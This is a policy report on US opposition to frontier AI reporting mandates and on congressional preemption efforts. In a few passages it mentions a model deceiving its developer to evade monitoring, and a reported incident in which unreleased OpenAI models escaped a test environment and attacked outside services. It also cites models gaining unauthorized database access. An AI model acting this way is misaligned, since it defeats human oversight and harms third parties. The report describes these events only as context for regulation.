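# Deregulatory opposition in the US to reporting mandates for frontier AI developers

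## What frontier AI reporting mandates require and who opposes them

A frontier AI reporting mandate legally requires the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, to publish information about a model and its risks or file it with a government body. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. The Trump administration, its adviser David Sacks and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed such laws, and the administration wants federal law to displace them (preemption). Legislators in California and New York wrote in their bills' findings that the major developers already publish safety documents voluntarily, but that not every company does so consistently and governments need to learn of serious incidents quickly. The dispute is about both whether developers should have to report at all and whether states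 may require it.

### The first federal mandate

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies had to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft.

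Training-compute thresholds such as 10^26 operations serve as a stand-in for capability, because a company can estimate how much computation it will use to train a model, but nobody can measure the model's capability before it exists. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalized the rule. All three state laws use the same 10^26 threshold as the order.

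### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a group of experts to suggest a more workable approach. State Senator Scott Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, and it became law on September 29, 2025.

*California SB 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers," whose gross revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies above the compute threshold need only publish a short report with each release (intended uses, languages, restrictions, and a way to reach the company), report incidents, and avoid misleading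 statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers can be fined for reporting failures, which matters for the claim that these laws burden startups.

Almost everything in the statute depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover discrimination, privacy or job losses.

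A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, what it does then, how it secures unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, though it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

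The state sets no standard that a framework must meet. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). However, a large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the act. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply with the act if it follows that framework and describes it honestly.

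Developers have 15 days after discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm: theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test built to provoke such behavior. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, called this requirement a world first and gave the example of a system that lies, during routine testing, about how well its safeguards work.

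The law has different rules for models that a company uses only in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The public can read a company's general account of how it handles internal risk, but not the findings sent to the state.

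SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, a small share of any company. Only the attorney general can sue for the reporting fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

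Legislators made several of these limits concessions to opponents, according to the committee's analysis. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions. They also moved the internal-use assessments from public disclosure to confidential filing. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry associations, still opposed the bill at that point, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted further amendments. Anthropic, one of the developers the bill would cover, supported it.

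### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced the text with a version much closer to California's law, and Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 after a unanimous House vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

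All three laws share the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue line and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. They differ as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
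| Internal-use risk summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Regular; every three months in the engrossed bill, unless the state accepts another schedule |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

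The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72-hour reporting period when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a long internal inquiry cannot delay the deadline. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement and help fund the office that supervises them. Illinois requires a similar ownership filing.

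Audits are the largest difference. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that California's legislators dropped them and that New York removed a similar requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Illinois kept them. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed act, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and followed its own framework. As in California, the company itself judges whether the framework is good enough.

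The California, New York and Illinois laws differ little in the main public documents they require, although opponents describe state AI rules as a patchwork. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, but warns companies to plan for different agencies, audit rules and whistleblower rules. It overstates one of those differences by presenting Illinois's anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers as an advance on California's approach. California's SB 53 already requires such a channel, with the same monthly updates.

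California and New York also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois has a comparable provision but will accept only a federal standard that includes audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. No such federal standard was available when the states wrote these clauses.

### Reports on AI research automation

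The newest demand concerns AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing this work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that examined their letter, found empirical support for the claim that automation is advancing quickly, but much less agreement on how far it will speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be. The companies hold much of the evidence that could settle these questions.

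*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require each covered developer to report how much of its AI research is automated. Developers would file every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. This follows securities law, which requires public companies to file quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. The filings would center on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a human examines. Companies' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours saved, would only supplement those figures.

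Unlike the quarterly reports required by securities law, which investors can read, these filings would go to the government in confidence, with public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight. The group's rules would cover developers that pass 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so they would apply to a well-funded company with little revenue that escapes most of SB 53. The group also wants regulators to revise the compute threshold periodically, since more efficient methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

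The Institute for Progress wants Congress to mandate transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reports, whistleblower protection and publication of the documents that set out how a model should behave. It recommends that companies publish metrics on automation itself voluntarily, and explicitly rejects a legal mandate for them. Publication would let outside researchers see the numbers, which a confidential filing would not. But the institute also reports that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary publication will produce comparable figures.

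Of the laws already in force, SB 53 comes closest to these proposals because it requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's version will be slightly stricter from January 2027, when developers will need the state's agreement to report on any schedule other than quarterly. Neither law requires companies to report how much of their research they have automated. The institute adds that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a July 2026 incident in which unreleased models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services. This is consistent with the statutory definitions, under which an escape without death or injury counts as a reportable incident only if it involved both deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk, or if it caused catastrophe-scale harm.

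### The opponents and what they object to

After a December 2025 executive order against state AI regulation, the Trump administration released a policy framework in March 2026 that called for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to preempt state AI laws (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, when he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and other technology startups, sits on the same council (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The leading AI developers are not united behind these opponents. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry lobbying against SB 315 in Illinois, according to the NYU Stern Center.

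Some opponents object only to the states writing the rules. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A supporter of that draft can want SB 53 overridden and still favor a reporting mandate. Americans for Responsible Innovation also supports a federal standard for companies, but with floor preemption, which displaces weaker state requirements and leaves stricter ones in force.

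Andreessen Horowitz's best-known argument is the broader one that government, at any level, should police harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. On that view, the internal-use summaries are hard to defend because they concern models that no customer has used, while basic disclosure about a released product is easier to accept.

Opposition to all mandates is harder to document. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the ten worst kinds of AI policy, but the list covers state measures and does not address what the institute would accept from Congress. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute largely welcomed a voluntary agreement that the White House and several leading AI companies released in October 2026, describing it as a path toward self-regulation.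 Praising a voluntary agreement does not amount to rejecting every legal duty, and Londono also wrote that the agreement left questions about frontier AI governance unanswered.

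## The arguments of David Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz against disclosure rules

Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) share most of their arguments but use them differently. Sacks mainly attacks particular companies and bills, while the firm has published its own policy program, including a short list of disclosures it would accept Congress requiring.

### Regulatory capture

In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The accusation has a serious economic argument behind it, since an established company can pay for lawyers and compliance staff and so may welcome rules that smaller rivals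 can't afford to follow.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing." He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He added that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry. When it endorsed the bill a month earlier, Anthropic (2025) argued that SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and would keep competition from pushing them to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, its plan for a federal law, also exempted startups, based on revenue or research spending.

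The regulatory capture argument against SB 53 is wrong about startups. The act exempts companies below its compute threshold and requires little of those below its revenue threshold. The law could still help Anthropic against other large developers, because a company that already publishes safety documents gives up little when publication becomes mandatory. But a large rival can remove that advantage by publishing the same documents.

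Sacks's claim about who was driving state regulation was weak when he made it but has become stronger since. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only three weeks before it became law, and Wiener had based the bill on the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. But by summer 2026, Anthropic was pressing states for tougher rules. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

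The accusation of fear-mongering has become less credible. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, describes risks once considered hypothetical as now documented. It cites models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. One author has since joined Anthropic and another now works at the California office that receives the filings, so the report is not a neutral assessment of the law. Still, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's unreleased models was of the same kind.

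### The patchwork and a single federal standard

At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said he worried that America "could lose the AI race" if it had 1,200 different state AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Andreessen Horowitz argues more concretely that a startup that has to change its product for each new state law must take engineers away from building and selling it, so a patchwork of laws can cripple a small company even if it only burdens a large one. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, gives the example of a startup that must provide safety data in some states, copyright information in another and warning labels in yet another (Perault, *AI Model Facts*).

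This argument is stronger against state AI law in general than against frontier reporting. Only three of the laws in question are frontier mandates, and they put most of their duties on large developers. A large developer that discovers a reportable incident in 2027 can prepare one account for the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois and send the same account to California, after checking each state's definitions. The duplication adds some legal work. Illinois's annual audit probably costs far more, but it is an additional duty rather than a duplicated one, and a federal law with an audit requirement would impose it too.

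Neither side has reliably estimated the cost of the duplication. Perault says compliance could be "extraordinarily expensive" because companies will spend heavily to avoid penalties for errors, but he gives no estimate. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain in *The Evidence Gap*, a later article about court challenges to state laws, that judges almost never have the data to weigh such laws' costs against their benefits, but the firm's own claims about cost lack that data too.

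A single federal reporting standard would answer the objection that state laws create a patchwork, and several have been proposed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office. It would also preempt the California, New York and Illinois laws.

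A single federal standard would not necessarily be lighter than state rules. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California counts it only if it results in death or injury. Developers would probably have to report more incidents, though to fewer agencies.

### What Andreessen Horowitz would accept

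Andreessen Horowitz does support a federal transparency mandate, though a narrow one. It first gave the idea to Axios (2025) in April of that year under the name "AI Model Facts," and compared it to the nutrition label on food. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* later suggested that Congress consider requiring the developers of base models to disclose:

- who built the model
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers
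- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or license.

Less powerful models would be exempt, and no company would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights. An earlier version of the list also included the location of the company's headquarters and possibly scores on well-established benchmarks.

This is close to the short release report that SB 53 already requires of smaller companies above the compute threshold. The two sides therefore disagree little about disclosing basic facts on a released product. The firm's list omits everything else the state laws were written to obtain: safety frameworks, risk assessments, incident reports and any information about models in internal use. The firm published the roadmap after Newsom signed SB 53, as The Daily Upside noted, so California's version was already available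 to it.

The omission follows from the firm's view of what disclosure is for. Perault asks whether a piece of information helps someone choose and use an AI product, and a customer choosing a chatbot has little use for a summary of weapons tests. However, SB 53 is mainly meant to protect people who could be harmed by the product even if they never use it. They need a regulator or an outside researcher to know about the danger. Clark also compares disclosure to a product label, but the labels he has in mind include those on medicine and aircraft.

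Perault would leave safety disclosure voluntary, and expects developers to compete to offer the most useful information. He cites Anthropic's published safety policy as an example. Anthropic expects competition to work the other way, with developers disclosing less as the race tightens. The evidence so far fits Anthropic's expectation somewhat better. Both the state legislators and the Institute for Progress found gaps in what companies disclose voluntarily. (Perault also argues that forcing companies to predict risks violates the First Amendment, which is a separate objection from cost or usefulness.)

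### Startups and the compute threshold

Sacks returned to the subject of startups on October 17, 2026, the day after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. He asked whether the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," but that the bill as drafted would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On November 30 he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

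Sacks was right that the draft came from Anthropic. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of Anthropic's policy framework into legislative language. Under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

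Supporters of regulation criticized the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would find it very hard to stop a dangerous model. Like Sacks, Hashim saw a business motive, but thought Anthropic was protecting itself from the government, whereas Sacks alleges that it wants to burden startups. Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption language, which Cimino admitted was "not precise enough."

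Whether Sacks is right about startups depends on whether the draft also sets a financial threshold. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework Anthropic published in June applied only to models above 10^25 operations whose developers also earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Cimino's description suggests that the draft kept this financial threshold, but does not prove it.

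Suppose a startup with $20 million in revenue and $200 million in annual research spending trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 does not cover the startup, because the model used only a fifth of the threshold computation. Under Anthropic's draft, the model is at twice the compute threshold. If the draft kept the June framework's second test, the startup is exempt, since its revenue and research spending both fall far short. If compute is the only test, Sacks's objection is correct, because the draft covers a company using about one-fiftieth of the computation he attributes to leading models.

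Some arithmetic also supports his word "eventually." If the cost of a given amount of computation halves every two years, it falls tenfold in about 6.6 years (log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings). A training run that costs $50 million today would then cost $5 million, and a fixed threshold would apply to companies with a tenth of the budget. On the same assumption, a threshold of 10^25 would apply to a company with any given budget about 6.6 years earlier than California's 10^26 would. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, calls any fixed number "a time bomb" in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* and points out that AI chips became about 1,000 times faster in a decade. Faster chips also cost more, so the price of computation has not necessarily fallen that far.

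Appenzeller also complains that startups may not know whether a threshold covers them, even if lawmakers keep it up to date. Many startups build on an open model that someone else trained. If the law counts the computation used in that training, they would need a figure that the model's developer may never have published.

A revenue test solves most of this, as the firm more or less accepts. Appenzeller says that most companies have lawyers by the time they reach around half a billion dollars in revenue, and that compliance then becomes "a speed bump" rather than something that kills them. His remaining objection concerns a company that reached a $500 million annual run rate after about 15 months with only tens of employees. Even that company would get some extra time under SB 53, because the statute's test is based on actual revenue in the previous calendar year, while a run rate projects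 recent sales over a full year. A business with that much revenue can also afford to hire someone to write the reports.

Supporters of regulation have not agreed on one threshold either. LawAI, a legal research group, recommended compute as a first filter, combined with exemptions and tests of what a model can do. In 2025, Anthropic was concerned that 10^26 might miss some powerful models, which helps explain why it later proposed a lower number. Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the size threshold, but WIRED noted that a handful of well-funded ones might. The dispute over a bill that combines 10^25 with a revenue or spending test is about those few companies.

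### Regulating use, and relying on liability

Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws regulating AI models are misguided, and that exempting startups only limits the damage. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047 even in a version that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Anjney Midha explained in an interview with a16z that the bill still regulated models rather than their misuse.

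Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that the law should treat AI as it treats hammers and the internet. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how to make hammers, and lawmakers let engineers develop the internet's basic protocols freely while holding people responsible for what they did online. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal when someone commits them with AI. Perault argues that rules on development slow down honest companies without changing criminals' liability. Appenzeller adds that criminals can use a foreign model.

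The argument works well for fraud, where there is a user to prosecute, but poorly for a model that escapes its developer's control, because there may be no user who misused it. Appenzeller dismissed that danger after SB 53 became law, arguing that models could work alone for at most a few hours on very simple tasks. Events in 2026 have made that description out of date. In its own roadmap, the firm takes the danger more seriously and suggests that a federal office test models for their ability to evade human control and to assist in attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Such tests would examine what a model can do before anyone misuses it. To test the most advanced systems, the office would probably need some information from the companies that hold them.

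In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slowing frontier development, Sacks offered another alternative. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and told them to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption and for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability has advantages over a statute like SB 53. It needs no compute threshold, and it gives companies of every size a reason to look for dangers before they have to pay damages. It also avoids the complaint an analyst made for the Chamber of Progress that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" (Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*).

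Liability is poorly suited to revealing a danger before it causes harm, especially inside a company. Suppose a model in internal use deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and staff catch it in time. Nobody can sue because nobody was injured, and the market can't react because customers don't hear about it. SB 53 would still require a report if the deception materially raised catastrophic risk. If the model did injure an outsider, a lawsuit might force the company to hand over its records, but only after the victim had worked out whose model was responsible. The victim might also have to prove negligence, since product liability normally covers things a company has supplied to others.

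Sacks was arguing against government approval of models, and his case for liability is compatible with a duty to report. Reporting can support liability, because an incident report may give an injured person the evidence they need.

### The race with China and the cost of reporting

More broadly, Sacks fears that regulation will make the United States lose its lead over China. He cited a survey in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, considered AI more beneficial than harmful. Those attitudes don't show whether filing a safety report delays a model. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz offers a more plausible mechanism in the firm's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, arguing that uncertainty about regulation discourages American companies from releasing open models, so developers turn to Chinese ones. But Appenzeller blames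 the same slowdown in open releases partly on fear of being sued. If he is right, the liability that Sacks recommends would also hurt the United States in the race with China.

There is little direct evidence on whether reporting slows developers. SB 53 requires no waiting period or agency approval, so its burden should come mostly from staff time and from changes companies make because they know others will read their documents. Ziosi and colleagues write that AI made striking advances in fields from mathematics to coding in the year after the law passed. That makes a large slowdown unlikely, but a small one is still possible, since no one knows how fast the same companies would have moved without the law, and its duties applied for only part of that year.

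The law's safety benefits are equally hard to measure. Ziosi and colleagues treat basic questions as open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also say that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some supporters stress that SB 53 mostly formalizes existing practice. That is a good answer to objections about cost, but it also means the law can have added only limited safety so far. Their better argument is that the law prevents companies from quietly doing less later.

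Opponents have a stronger case when they argue that such laws tend to expand. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI warned that California might create the "CEQA of AI innovation," referring to a 1970 environmental law that began as a simple requirement and became a source of long legal battles over construction. Within a year, Illinois had added an audit requirement, Anthropic was asking states to go further, and Ziosi and colleagues had written that more should follow SB 53. But the comparison exaggerates the present danger, because only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's reporting fines, and a late report does not halt a model's release.

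### Reports on AI research automation

Neither Sacks nor Andreessen Horowitz appears to have taken a public position on reports about AI research automation. Sacks came closest when he said that some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable for true frontier companies. The draft includes provisions on the risks of automated research, which Hashim considers an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, but Sacks did not specify which ideas he meant.

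The firm's position has to be inferred. Its opposition to regulating development suggests that it would oppose quarterly filings on how a company does its research, which has little to do with how a product is used. But it supports federal testing of dangerous capabilities, so it might accept a government office that measures automation itself. It would probably also object to the scope of the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which sets a threshold of $100 million in training costs but none for revenue. Appenzeller says that some startups have reached that level of training costs within their first 12 months.

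## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws several times since May 2025, and every attempt so far has failed. The early proposals would have stopped states from regulating AI and put no federal rules in place. By the summer of 2026, the main House bill offered developers relief from state reporting mandates only in exchange for federal ones.

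### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

States could have kept laws that removed legal obstacles to AI, general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. These exceptions would not have covered a frontier reporting mandate, because the text barred states from imposing documentation requirements on AI, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed rely on civil fines.

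Senate Republicans had to change the proposed moratorium on state AI laws because they were using budget reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but each provision must have more than an incidental effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants (BEAD funds). A state that wanted part of a new $500 million would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws, but it could have declined the money and kept enforcing them. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording might also endanger states' existing shares of the $42 billion program.

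Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that the moratorium threatened laws protecting children and musicians. Her state had recently banned the unauthorized use of AI to imitate an artist's voice. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the period to five years and exempted laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name or likeness. But the exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use that phrase to challenge almost any of these laws in court, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later.

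### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

Several Republicans had already opposed the proposal, including Senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop it because it would take away their states' power to protect residents. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill when she voted for it, and would have voted no if she had.

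However, the lopsided vote exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium because the compromise had collapsed and he was going to lose anyway. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans to reach a majority, so the real division may have been close to even. Senators were also voting on a specific proposal that tied preemption to broadband money and offered no federal protections in return. Cruz kept working on preemption afterward, and Blackburn later proposed a federal AI law that would displace some state rules.

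### The defense bill and the White House framework

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which members are reluctant to vote down. Trump supported the idea and declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). But many of the same Republican governors and state officials objected, and the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Scalise conceded in early December that the bill was the wrong place for preemption, and the final text did not include it.

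In an executive order that month, Trump told his advisers to draft a legislative proposal, which the White House released on March 20, 2026. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and argued that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

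The framework proposed almost no requirements for frontier developers. It recommended that national security agencies learn to understand the most capable models and consult the companies that build them. It did not propose that developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents or hire auditors, and it advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator. Its effect on reporting mandates would have been much like that of the 2025 moratorium, but with no end date.

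### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

These failures showed that preemption would need Democratic support. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that this is true even with the White House and the courts involved. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support a bill.

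On June 2, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its plan to build a federal law from the state ones. OpenAI asked Congress to require public safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and annual audits, and to preempt state laws on the same risks once those rules were in place. It also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under the plan, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

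The blueprint goes further than the state laws on AI research automation, which OpenAI discusses as "recursive self-improvement." Developers would publicly describe how they track progress toward it and share measurements with CAISI, which would develop the measurement methods. Outside assessors would check the measurements periodically. The blueprint is narrower than the state laws on incident reporting, which it limits to incidents "involving deployed models." An escape during internal testing, like the one at OpenAI the following month, might not count.

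### The June draft

The 269-page Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have left in place laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws, and the right to sue under common law.

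In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have had to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Jay Obernolte's office. The auditor would have judged whether the framework was adequate, an assessment no state law requires. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same as in California. State attorneys general could have received the reports and enforced the federal rules in court.

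Trahan's office, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), distinguished state laws that the draft would "federalize," including all three frontier mandates, from laws it would preempt, such as a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. The two groups differ in whether a federal duty replaces the state's, but the legal effect on the state is the same. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not make this distinction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption clause could cover all three frontier laws. It also reported that the federal disclosure and audit duties would expire after three years, so Congress would have had to renew those as well.

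The draft also included a small version of Andreessen Horowitz's "AI Model Facts." A federal standards agency would have designed a template for documenting much the same basic facts about a model, to supplement safety reporting rather than replace it.

Preemption drew objections from both left and right. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum, and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall.

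### The FRONTIER Act

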